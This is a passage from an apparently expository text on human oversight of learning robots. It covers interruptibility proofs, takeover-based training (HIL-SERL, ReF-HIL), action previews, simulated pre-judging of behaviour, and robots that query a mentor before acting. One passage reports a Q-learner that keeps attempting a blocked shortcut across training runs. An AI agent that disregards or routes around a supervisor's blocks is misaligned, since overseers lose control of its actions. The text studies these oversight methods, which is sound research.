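If the teacher turns the robot back at the edge, Safe Sarsa uses the move the robot would have chosen there. Apart from the effect of random moves, it rates the step towards the edge 9, as Q-learning does.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this result to any situation in which the action carried out differs from the one the learner chose, whether because of a teacher, a safety rule or a worn motor. As before, Q-learning and a form of Sarsa similar to the repaired version both learn the behaviour that would be best if nothing changed their actions.

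Ignoring changes to a program's moves is useful when the changes will stop after training, but not when they will continue. In one test, a program crosses a grid to reach a goal and can pick up a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky brings a small reward but makes many of the program's later moves random. Ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid the bottle, but Q-learning went for it because it ignored the difference between the moves it chose and those it made. For the same reason, a delivery robot that uses Q-learning might take a short cut over rough ground that damages its steering.

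Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if the program had recorded the moves the agent intended instead of the moves it executed. The random moves would then have looked like a property of the world. So a designer can record the executed action when an interference is temporary, such as a teacher's rescue, and the intended action when it is permanent, such as a damaged wheel.

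A learner that ignores blocks may also keep running into them. In another test, a supervisor program blocked a shortcut worth 3 points and made the learner abort the task instead, which lost it 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning still settled on attempting the shortcut, because it attributed the loss to "abort", the action carried out, and continued to rate the shortcut at its full value. A separate penalty for the attempt would have lowered that rating.

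### The price of a guarantee

The proofs about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold only if the learner carries out every action in every situation infinitely often. If the teacher always stops the robot at the stairwell, the robot never carries out "forward" there, so the proofs no longer apply.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some actions through. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a situation, the robot makes a random move with probability c/√n, and an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c′/√n. The constants c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1. With four moves available, the chance that the robot drives forward at random and nobody stops it is

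1/4 × c/√n × c′/√n = cc′ / (4n)

If both constants are 1, the teacher never stops the robot on the first visit, and the robot has a 1 in 4 chance of falling. Over 1,000 visits, random moves alone would cause about 1.9 falls on average. If c′ is 0.05, the teacher stops 95 percent of attempts on the first visit and a larger share on later visits, so the average drops to about 0.09 falls. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, so in theory the falls never end, but they become very rare.

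The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it does not cover a fall that destroys the robot. At a real stairwell, the designer would have to always block the move that causes the fall and give up the guarantee for that move.

In practice, complete blocking seems to do little harm to learning. Saunders and colleagues compared the blocked programs with the punished ones and did not find that replacing moves made the games harder to learn. They had worried that it would, because the same choice would sometimes have a different result. Abel and colleagues also found no sign that blocking excessive speeds harmed learning in Catcher.

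### Takeovers on real robots

By the mid-2020s, researchers were training physical robot arms with a person ready to take the controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, the takeover system mentioned earlier. Robot arms trained with it learned to insert memory cards into a computer, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt, among other tasks.

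The person first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure to train a classifier that rewards the robot when it completes the task. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that, the robot practises while the person uses a hand-held controller to steer it out when it gets stuck and away from situations it cannot recover from. The person steps in often at first and hardly at all by the end.

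Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt, including pauses and computation. The robot started each of the twelve skills from scratch, and training them all took almost 24 hours. After training, it succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each skill.

The corrections mattered a lot for some tasks. When the robot trained without them but with ten times as many demonstrations, it inserted the memory card in 48 percent of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, it succeeded every time without corrections.

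HIL-SERL records the person's action and its result, so it credits the result to the action carried out. This avoids the worst mistakes in the table above, but the program still has no record that the person rejected the robot's own choice. It can also give the robot credit for a rescue. If the delivery robot drives up to the edge and the teacher then steers it to a lift worth 10, Q-learning rates the approach to the edge at 9, even if the robot would have driven over the edge on its own. The HIL-SERL paper advises against long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because they inflate the robot's estimates.

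*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by treating a takeover as evidence against what the robot had just done. The program looks at up to ten of the robot's actions immediately before each takeover. It lowers their ratings until their average is below the rating of a reference action, learned from successful human behaviour, by at least the penalty for one step. Suppose the penalty is 1, the reference action at the stairwell is "left", rated 10, and "forward" is rated 12. The program would lower the rating of "forward" relative to "left" until it was no higher than 9.

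The robot acts ten times a second, so this correction covers at most the last second before the takeover. If the person takes longer than that to react, the rating of the original mistake doesn't change.

The robot learned five tasks, including plugging in a power lead and routing two cables. It first reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, not counting 20 demonstrations per task and some preliminary training. In final tests, it succeeded in 91.7 to 100 percent of attempts.

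Imitating a person's corrections can hold a robot back. In an experiment on the cable task, the researchers compared the standard program with a version that also lost points for departing from the reference action. After about 70 minutes, the standard program succeeded in 90 percent of attempts and the other version in 45 percent. They trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, people's actions are not always the best available, and a robot can learn from a takeover that its action was bad without copying exactly what the person did next.

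According to *ReF-HIL*, some other systems penalise behaviour that leads to a takeover, and a 2026 system called GAINS chooses conservative actions to make one less likely. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that adapt large models trained to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One of these, HAPO, uses takeovers to steer such models away from unsatisfactory motions.

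### Success is not the same as safety

The HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL experiments measured how often the robot completed its task, how quickly it did so and how much of the time a person was in control. Neither counted collisions, dropped objects or damage during training, and neither included a robot that was penalized for harmful actions but had no person to block them. They show that takeovers help robots learn quickly, but they do not repeat the comparison Saunders and colleagues made in video games.

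The share of time under human control is a poor substitute for a count of harms, because people also take over when a robot is just stuck. The share could also fall because the person has become less watchful.

The HIL-SERL paper reports that training left the delicate computer parts undamaged and that the assembled computer started up. However, the robot also had a separate controller that limited its movements when it touched objects, so that even random actions would be safe.

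ReF-HIL lets the person mark situations from which the robot cannot recover, but it treats them as failures to finish the task. Their value is the sum of the penalties for every remaining step, with no success at the end. If the penalty is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, that value can never be lower than −10. A plug that has rolled out of reach and a broken gripper would therefore count as equally bad. To teach the robot the difference, the designer would have to add a separate penalty for damage.

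Takeovers also require a task slow enough for a person to follow. A robot trained with HIL-SERL learned to knock a single block out of a wooden tower with a whip. The researchers considered corrections impractical for such a fast movement, so they relied on 30 demonstrations instead.

Unlike the Atari programs, these robots have no classifier to block harmful actions after the person leaves. A perfect score in 100 test attempts is reassuring for a robot that inserts memory cards, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a delivery robot that passes an open stairwell 1,000 times a year would fall about 30 times.

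## How can a teacher see a harmful action coming?

People who supervise a robot arm usually watch it move and take over when something looks wrong. By then, the harmful movement may already have begun. To step in earlier, a teacher has to know what the robot is about to do, correctly predict what will happen, and have time to stop it. A preview shows what the robot is about to do, but the teacher still has to predict the result and react in time.

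### How much time a preview gives

A teacher can work out the time to spare as

spare time = length of preview − reaction time − stopping time

Suppose the delivery robot shows the next 2 seconds of its path. The teacher needs 0.8 seconds to notice that the path crosses the top of the stairs and press a button, and the robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop. That leaves 2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6 seconds to spare. If the robot drives twice as fast with the same brakes, it needs 1.2 seconds to stop, which leaves no spare time. At the original speed, the robot goes over the edge if the teacher glances away for a second. The formula slightly underestimates the spare time, because a braking robot covers less ground than one at full speed.

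Many robots make a new plan before they have finished the last one, and the preview changes with each plan. The teacher may therefore get less notice of a harmful movement than the full length of the preview. If the delivery robot updates its 2-second preview every half second, the teacher gets between 1.5 and 2 seconds' notice. In the worst case, the time to spare drops from 0.6 seconds to 0.1.

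A longer preview gives more notice, but forecasts become less reliable further ahead, and the robot may change its plan. Another solution is to make the robot wait before it moves, as SPARC does for two seconds, so that it needs no time to stop. Over 1,000 actions, these pauses would add more than half an hour.

### Harms that begin earlier

At the stairwell, the teacher can prevent the fall at the last moment, but other harms become unavoidable long before they happen. Suppose a ramp leads down to the stairs and is too steep for the robot's brakes. Once the robot turns onto the ramp, perhaps 20 seconds before the fall, it can no longer stop. The teacher therefore has to warn it before it turns, but a 2-second preview at that point shows only clear floor. A teacher who knows the building could still give the warning in time, but the preview would not help them do it.

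Some harms give no visible warning. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can change from safe to unsafe almost instantly. A preview could show that the robot plans to open its gripper, but not that the cup is about to slip.

### Ways of showing an intended action

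The Nexi robot named its next move aloud, and Sophie looked at the object it was about to use. Speech works when the robot has only a few moves, each with a familiar name. A glance shows the target but not the route the robot will take to it.

People also read intentions from body movement. *Action Anticipation* (2018) describes an experiment in which an actor picked up a ball and either gave it to one of three people or placed it on the table in front of one of them. Observers tried to tell which of the six actions was coming, first with the human actor and then with a robot making human-like movements. The paper argues that robots should coordinate their whole bodies so that people can read their goals. This kind of preview needs no screen, but no one can read it until the robot starts moving.

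A path drawn on a screen shows the robot's route in advance, but Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, point out that depth and angle are hard to judge on a flat display. This difficulty matters more for a gripper reaching over a cup than for a car on a road. The team therefore used a headset that draws the path in the space around the robot.

A path may represent the robot's plan or a forecast of what will happen if the robot carries out that plan. A gripper's planned path does not show whether the gripper will knock over a cup. A forecast can include such effects, but it can be wrong.

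### Predictive Preference Learning

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used on-screen forecasts to teach a simulated car to reach its destination through heavy traffic. Training works as follows:

1. Every ten steps, the car selects an action, and a program forecasts where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps.
2. The screen shows the forecast as a line of dots, which are red if the path leads to a collision and green if it is safe.
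3. If the teacher expects the car to crash, leave the road or otherwise go wrong, they take over with a game controller.
4. The program records the teacher's actions and the actions that the car would have taken, and uses both to train the car's policy.

The teacher has little time to react. Each forecast covers one second and starts where the previous one ended, so if a collision comes just after an update, the teacher sees it on the screen almost as it happens. The simulation also seems to have run faster than real time, since a session of 10,000 steps took 12 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds for every ten steps.

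Early takeovers also leave a gap in what the car learns. If the teacher always steers away early, the car never gets close to the danger, so the recordings contain no corrections from there. Cai and colleagues fill this gap by copying each correction to positions the car would have reached without the takeover.

Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the stairwell and the teacher steers it left into a lift. The program records that left is better than forward at the robot's current position. It also records the same preference at the next L positions on the forecast path, although the robot never reached them. If L is 4, each step of the takeover produces five records, so a ten-step takeover produces 50.

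The program then adjusts the policy to reduce the preference loss:

loss = −average of log σ( β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s) )

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, a⁺ is the teacher's action and a⁻ is the robot's. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how much a difference in probability counts.

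If the policy gives forward a probability of 0.7 and left a probability of 0.1, σ is about 0.45 and the loss is about 0.80. If training changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.8, σ rises to about 0.57 and the loss falls to about 0.56. The program also adds an ordinary imitation loss, which rewards the policy for reproducing the teacher's actions at positions the robot actually visited.

#### How far to spread a correction

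The copied corrections are guesses, because nobody asked the teacher what to do at the later positions. Suppose the lift doorway is on the robot's left for the next four steps, followed by a wall and then the stairs. If L is 2, the robot learns nothing about the positions closer to the stairs. If L is 8, it also learns to turn left into the wall.

Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between the teacher's expected total reward J(teacher) and the robot's J(robot) is limited as follows:

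J(teacher) − J(robot) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

The notation O(…) means the gap is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The term ε measures how far training is from minimising the preference loss. The term δ_dist measures the mismatch between the positions in the preference records and those the robot visits on its own. It shrinks as L grows, because the records then cover more of the path ahead. The term δ_pref measures how much the copied corrections differ from what the teacher would do, and it grows with L.

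The formula does not give the best value of L, so the researchers looked for it by experiment. In the driving task, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. They used 4 for driving and for a simulated arm that wiped a table, and 6 for an arm that placed a metal ring over a peg.

#### Results with people and simulated teachers

Five students with driving licences taught the car after practising with the controls until they completed ten successful runs in a row. In other experiments, a trained program acted as the teacher. The table compares Predictive Preference Learning with Proxy Value Propagation, the best of the earlier methods in every test. Proxy Value Propagation also learns from takeovers but does not use forecasts for training.

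| Task and teacher | Teacher's own success | Predictive Preference Learning | Proxy Value Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | 95% | 76% (2,900 of 10,000 steps by the teacher) | 46% (4,900 of 10,000) |
| Driving, program | 83% | 80% (1,200 of 6,000) | 56% (2,500 of 10,000) |
| Wiping a table, program | 84% | 80% (200 of 2,000) | 58% (2,300 of 4,000) |
| Placing a ring, program | 60% | 51% (48,000 of 200,000) | 35% (49,000 of 200,000) |

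The car came closer to its teacher's level when the program taught it than when people did, even though the people drove better. This is possibly because the program needed no time to react. It took over as soon as the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. Tests with such a teacher are therefore weak evidence of whether a person would have enough time.

The results also do not show what the preview itself contributed, because the simulated driver used the same forecasts to decide when to take over, whichever method was learning. The differences in the driving test therefore come from what each method did with the corrections. Spreading them across the forecast positions clearly helped. With a simulated teacher and 10,000 steps, the full method succeeded in 81 percent of drives, compared with 42 percent using only the imitation loss and 4 percent using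 only the preference loss. The rejected action also mattered, since the car succeeded in 36 percent of drives when it simply imitated the teacher's action at every forecast position.

The forecasts did not need to be perfect. The program first produced them by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible on a real road. When it instead used a simple model of how a car moves, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, the success rate fell from 81 to 78 percent. However, this tested learning with a simulated teacher, and a person relying on that forecast would get no warning of a car about to pull out.

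Cai and colleagues plot a safety cost for each training session with a person, and it falls as the car learns. Their comparison of the methods covers success, reward, distance travelled and the amount of human control, but not the number of crashes during training, so it cannot show whether the preview prevented any.

### A planned motion in a headset

Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to a real robot arm with a system called PHIL, short for Proactive Human-in-the-Loop. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, which take 1.5 seconds to carry out, but it replaces the plan with a new one after half a second. The teacher's headset shows the planned paths of the gripper's two tips, one in red and one in blue, with darker colours for later actions. The distance between the tips shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

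If the robot does not change its plan, the teacher can see a harmful movement 1 to 1.5 seconds before it happens. A teacher who reacts in 0.8 seconds would have 0.2 to 0.7 seconds left to change the arm's course.

To take over, the teacher holds down a trigger on a hand controller and guides the arm. Meanwhile, the policy keeps planning from the arm's current position, and the headset shows each new plan, but the robot does not carry it out. When a plan looks acceptable, the teacher releases the trigger and the robot continues on its own.

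Each rejected plan becomes part of a training pair. The program pairs it with the 30 actions that the arm actually carried out from the same moment. If the takeover begins just as a new plan appears and lasts slightly less than 2 seconds, the teacher sees four plans. The program treats the last one as accepted and the other three as rejected, which gives three pairs. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the executed motion than the rejected one. It uses

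Δ = ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)
loss = −average of log σ(βΔ)

where A⁻ is the rejected plan, A⁺ is the executed motion and ℓ measures how badly the policy reproduces a motion. The policy also continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

Both motions start from a position the arm was actually in, so PHIL does not have to estimate how far a correction applies. But it learns nothing directly about the positions the rejected plan would have led to. The executed motion can also include actions the robot chose after the teacher let go.

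#### What the preview added

The robot learned to pick up a banana, fold a towel and put a lemon in a drawer. It also learned to place a pot on a stove, move a carrot into the pot and close the lid. Jiang and colleagues used two types of policy. The diffusion policy produces a motion by gradually refining random noise, while X-VLA is a pretrained model guided by camera images and written instructions.

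For each test, a teacher corrected the robot during five practice episodes, and the trained robot then made 25 attempts. PHIL was compared with HG-DAgger, in which the teacher watches without a headset and the robot imitates the corrections. The diffusion policy's average success rate was 30.0 percent without corrections, 44.0 percent with HG-DAgger, and 70.3 percent with PHIL. For X-VLA, the averages were 31.6, 57.8, and 76.9 percent.

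PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the preview and the training loss, so these figures do not show which one helped. Jiang and colleagues separated their effects in further tests of the diffusion policy, using the fewest demonstrations. The table gives the average success over the four tasks. In the mixed condition, the teacher had a preview in two of the five correction episodes.

| How the robot learned from corrections | No preview | Preview | Mixed |
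|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference for the correction over the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With imitation, the preview made little difference. It helped with the lemon (36 percent with it, 20 without) but not with the towel (40 with it, 48 without). Without a preview, preference training did slightly worse than imitation. The preview and preference training worked well only in combination. One likely reason is that an early correction heads straight for the goal, while one made after an error often begins by backing out, which teaches the robot to prefer backing out over its original plan.

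Plain imitation of mixed corrections did almost as well as PHIL, but preference training on the same corrections did worse than no corrections, which gave 16 percent. Each task's figure comes from only 25 attempts, so a gap of 8 points amounts to two attempts. Preference training's fall to 12 percent is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few attempts, and it suggests that a teacher who sometimes reacts late could undo the method's benefit.

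The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Robots trained on late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, as if the delivery robot were to back away from an empty stretch of floor. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes after training without a preview, and 21 in another 120 after training with one. Both groups learned by imitation, so the training loss cannot explain the difference. Because the count leaves out recoveries from real errors, it does not show whether the robots could still recover when they needed to.

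Jiang and colleagues did not report the number of collisions, dropped objects or other accidents during the correction episodes or afterwards. Their results show that previews can produce better training data. Whether a teacher with a headset prevents more harm than one without remains untested.

### Judging behaviour before any of it happens

A live preview gives the teacher only a second or two, but a teacher who judges simulated behaviour can take as long as they like. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. A program first learns from recorded movements to predict what each action will lead to. It then generates short sequences of behaviour, and the teacher labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The program learns a model of the reward from these labels, and the robot uses that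 model to plan its actions.

The program looks for sequences for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, very high or very low, or that differ from anything the teacher has labelled. The highly rated sequences are especially useful for safety, because if the model wrongly gives a high rating to driving down the stairs, the teacher can correct the rating before the robot tries to do so.

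In one experiment, a learner had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training but near it in the final test. Learners that could ask only about places they had visited learned nothing about the trap and failed 75 percent of the time. With ReQueST, the learner recognised every unsafe position and never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this contrast, and they used a program to supply the labels. They also collected the original recordings by letting the learner move at random, which could itself be dangerous, so they suggest using safe human demonstrations instead.

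Rahtz and colleagues did this in a three-dimensional simulated world, where the learner had to collect apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform to provide recordings. One person then spent 10 hours judging 700 clips, almost a minute for each, though each clip showed less than a second of movement. For each clip, this person drew a curve that rose as the learner approached an apple and dropped below zero near the edge.

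Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the ReQueST falls were mistakes by the people who made the recordings. Removing the recordings that contained falls did not make the trained learner noticeably less safe, so it could learn to avoid the edge without any example of a fall. The ReQueST learner collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

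The method works because a person can mark positions near the edge as bad. The porcelain cup is a problem because there may be no nearly unsafe position to mark. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the lesson also applies to porcelain ones.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DROPJ, that reduces the teacher's waiting time. In the paper's tests with a racing game, ReQueST needed more than three minutes to create each clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips behind one of its best models. With DROPJ, the teacher drives inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately visits dangerous places. The teacher then compares 500 pairs of clips, which takes about 66 minutes. For each pair, the teacher first judges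 whether each clip is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are. A preference based on safety counts for more in training than one based on speed.

The learner never left the road during training because it trained entirely in the learned simulator, whereas an ordinary learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. These figures exclude the 600 recorded drives used to build the simulator, in which people sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose. After training, the car still left the road at times, but significantly less often than when the teacher gave preferences without judging safety. It also drove more cautiously and earned less reward.

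DROPJ depends on correct safety judgements. The car stayed on the road even when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ partly tolerated error rates of up to 10 percent, but its performance collapsed beyond 15 percent. Unlimited time to answer makes such errors less likely, but it does not help if the teacher fails to recognise the danger or the simulator does not reproduce it.

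### Can bystanders' faces give a warning?

People often wince before something goes wrong. A robot that could read this reaction would not have to wait for a button press, and could also learn from bystanders. Earlier researchers mostly looked for reactions to failures that had already begun. For example, *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) collected webcam recordings of people watching robots and humans fail.

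In *Bad Idea, Right?* (2024), Parreira, Lingaraju and colleagues studied how people react before an outcome. Twenty-nine people watched 30 videos of robots or humans in action, each stopped before the outcome. The viewers predicted whether it would end well or badly while a webcam recorded their faces. The best programs at reading these faces were right about 60 percent of the time. Results improved when the researchers left out people who showed no reaction, but a robot cannot choose its bystanders in this way.

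The programs tried to work out what the viewer had predicted, not what happened next, so even a program that read faces perfectly would repeat the viewers' mistakes. The same recordings later formed part of a public competition, which Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) describe in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*. The organisers' program scored 0.564 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is the probability that the program gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen face of a viewer who expects a bad outcome than to one of a viewer who expects a good outcome. Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the organisers' program in at least one part of the competition.

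Accuracy at this level would cause many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a delivery robot's next 1,000 moves are harmful, and a program that reads faces classifies 60 percent of harmful moves and 60 percent of harmless ones correctly. It would catch 6 of the 10 harmful moves, but it would also stop the robot for 396 of the 990 harmless ones.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a camera worn around the neck to record the face from below the chin. Their program detected reactions to robot errors better than standard methods did, and worked especially well when its training data included the same person. But the robot had already made these errors, so the study does not show whether the program could detect a reaction early enough to prevent one.

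## When should a robot stop and ask?

A teacher can warn a robot only while watching it, and nobody can watch a robot for its whole working life. The robot could work alone most of the time if it knew when to stop and ask for advice before acting. Such a request is called a query. The robot needs to query often enough to avoid doing harm, but not so often that it tires its teacher.

### Pausing in unfamiliar surroundings

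A simple rule is to ask often in a new place and less often as the place becomes familiar. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, built this rule into a learning method loosely modelled on how people raise children. They tested it in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of square cells. Before each move, the robot follows these steps:

1. It looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how many queries it has already made in the same surroundings. This count is the familiarity, f.
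2. It pauses to ask with probability p^f, where the designer chooses a value of p between 0 and 1.
3. If it pauses, it offers the teacher two different actions. The teacher picks one or answers "either" or "neither". After "neither", the robot draws two actions again.
4. It carries out the chosen action and stores the answer.

In new surroundings, f is 0, so the chance of a query, p^f, is 1 and the robot always asks. If p is 0.5, the chance drops to 50 percent after one query and to about 0.1 percent after ten. If p is 0.99, it is still about 90 percent after ten.

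At the stairwell, the robot might offer "forward" and "left", and the teacher would pick left. The program then adjusts the policy to reduce

loss = −log [ π(a⁺ | s) / ( π(a⁺ | s) + π(a⁻ | s) ) ]

where a⁺ is the action the teacher chose and a⁻ the one the teacher rejected. If the policy gives both a probability of 0.25, the loss is 0.69. If training changes these to 0.4 for left and 0.05 for forward, the loss falls to 0.12. The answer therefore makes the robot less likely to drive forward on later visits, whereas a correction in SPARC leaves the rating of the rejected action unchanged.

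When the robot does not pause, it sometimes records what it does. It later shows the teacher two short clips and asks which is better.

In one gridworld, the learner had to reach a goal without falling into water, which ended the attempt. Frye and Feige trained it 1,000 times with each of four methods, each time until it had learned the best route. The table gives each method's averages.

| Method | Deaths during training | Queries before an action | Questions about recorded clips |
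|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Recorded clips only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Queries and clips, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Queries and clips, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The teacher answered about 50 questions with either method, but the learner died 47 times with clips only and less than once with p at 0.99. This is nearly a direct comparison of advice before and after an action, except that the queries also concentrated on unfamiliar places, where advice was most useful.

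The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, so the few deaths when p was 0.99 presumably came from moves the learner made without asking. After a single query, the learner already had a 1 percent chance of acting without asking.

### Doing better than the teacher

A robot that copies its teacher's preferences might never do better than its teacher. Frye and Feige address this with "maturation", in which the robot shows the teacher longer and longer clips. People may not recognise a clever move on its own, but they can often see that a sequence of moves ends well.

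The test took place in a garden where the learner had to water dry plants. The programmed teacher's own strategy, walking clockwise around the garden, watered about two plants in ten steps. Between two clips, the teacher preferred the one with more plants watered, after allowing for how many it could expect to water from each clip's final position.

With one-step clips, the learner found that the teacher would approve if it turned back to water a dry plant. It then moved on to clips of two, three and four steps, with 1,000 questions at each length. By the end, it did almost as well as an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five plants in ten steps.

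This learner became better than its teacher through feedback on clips of moves it had already made. In the water world, queries kept a different learner safe.

### A guarantee for a robot that asks

Counting earlier queries works in a gridworld, where the same surroundings recur, but a real robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore use the distance from earlier queries instead of the count. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot can become almost as safe as its teacher while asking less and less often.

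The robot's teacher, called a mentor, has a fixed way of acting. When the robot asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in its place. The robot starts with no knowledge and learns only from these answers. Some moves can never be undone, and nobody returns the robot to the start.

Here regret is how far the robot's expected total reward falls short of the mentor's, rather than the best possible total, when both start from the same place. Suppose the mentor would make one delivery an hour for a year, and the robot destroys itself in the first hour. Its regret includes every delivery it can no longer make, so it does not count as successful, although a learner stuck in Hell does under the weaker standard.

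The robot also needs a way to use advice beyond the exact spot where it received it. Plaut and colleagues therefore extend their assumption of local generalization to the mentor's advice:

| μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′) | ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the robot takes action a in state s. The left side compares the mentor's advice for the current state with advice borrowed from another state, s′. If the constant L is 0.05 per metre, advice from 2 metres away adds at most 10 percentage points of risk, and advice from 10 centimetres away adds at most half a percentage point.

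The trouble this assumption causes at edges can be avoided, because the distance need not be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the two spots would be far apart in a good description of the images. Similarly, the edge would be far from the corridor in a description that includes whether there is floor ahead.

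The robot then decides as follows:

1. An ordinary learning program proposes an action, as if no mistake could be permanent.
2. The robot looks through its stored advice for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a limit, ε, the robot makes a query, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.
4. If the state is close enough, the robot carries out the proposed action.

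The robot also makes queries at random on a fixed share of steps, because the learning program needs answers to improve.

Suppose the program proposes "forward" at the stairwell. The nearest stored advice to go forward comes from a state 1.5 units away, and the limit is 0.5, so the robot asks, and the mentor says "left". On the next visit, the robot can go left without asking, but it must ask again if the program proposes "forward", because advice to go left does not make going forward familiar. Under Frye and Feige's rule, by contrast, repeated queries make the place familiar, and the robot gradually stops asking there, whichever action the program proposes.

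#### What the guarantee costs

When the robot follows a wrong proposal without asking, it adds at most L × ε to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most L × ε times the expected number of wrong proposals. A smaller limit makes each mistake less dangerous, but the robot then needs advice at more closely spaced points. If n measurements describe a state, halving the limit multiplies the number of points by about 2^n.

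Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) for a robot that will run for T steps. Leaving out constants and a slowly growing logarithm, this gives

queries ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

extra risk ≈ T^(−1/(2n+2))

The extra risk is the total over all T steps, compared with the mentor's own risk. The table shows the results for a million steps.

| Measurements, n | Limit, ε | Queries | Extra risk |
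|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 320,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

The missing constants could be large, so an entry of 0.10 does not mean a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows how quickly the robot's requests for help increase with the number of measurements, from one step in ten with two measurements to more than half of all steps with ten. A camera image contains thousands of measurements, so a robot that used them all directly would ask almost all the time.

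The total risk is lower for a robot built to run longer, because the designer chooses the limit in advance and makes it stricter for a longer run. The improvement is slow. To halve the extra risk, T must be 64 times as large with two measurements, and about 4 million times as large with ten.

The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family of policies that a program could learn by ordinary means if mistakes were harmless. The earlier proof that a learner that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe covers mentors whose behaviour may follow any pattern, so the two results are consistent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* concludes that a program that can ask for help can learn, despite catastrophic risk, anything it could learn without that risk.

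Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it takes too much computation, and the robot has to observe its situation completely. They suggest giving the robot recorded data at the start, so that it would not have to ask about every part of its world.

### Fewer queries under stronger assumptions

Two earlier methods need far fewer queries because they assume more about the world. In the first, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the robot can hand a single move to an advisor, who carries it out. The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never make a move that permanently destroys value, and must have at least a small chance of making the best move.

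Under these conditions, the robot can infer that any move the advisor would ever make is safe. It therefore makes a move itself only if, under every hypothesis still on its list, the advisor would sometimes make that move.

Suppose the delivery robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, stairs lie ahead and the advisor always goes left. Under the second, a ramp lies ahead and the advisor goes forward half the time. The robot cannot drive forward until it rules out the first hypothesis, so it lets the advisor make the move. If the advisor goes forward even once, the first hypothesis is wrong. If the advisor goes left ten times in a row, the probability of the second hypothesis falls to about 0.1 percent. Once that probability is low enough, the robot discards the second hypothesis and goes left without help.

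Kosoy proves that the number of moves the robot hands over grows only as the fourth root of how far ahead it plans. For a million steps that is about 32, again leaving out constants. But the constants include the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. The proof also covers only cases where the true hypothesis is on the robot's list, so a robot whose list contained nothing like a stairwell would not have this guarantee.

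Kosoy's robot can also outperform its advisor, because it works out the best policy for the world it has identified. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their robot will come close to its mentor's level.

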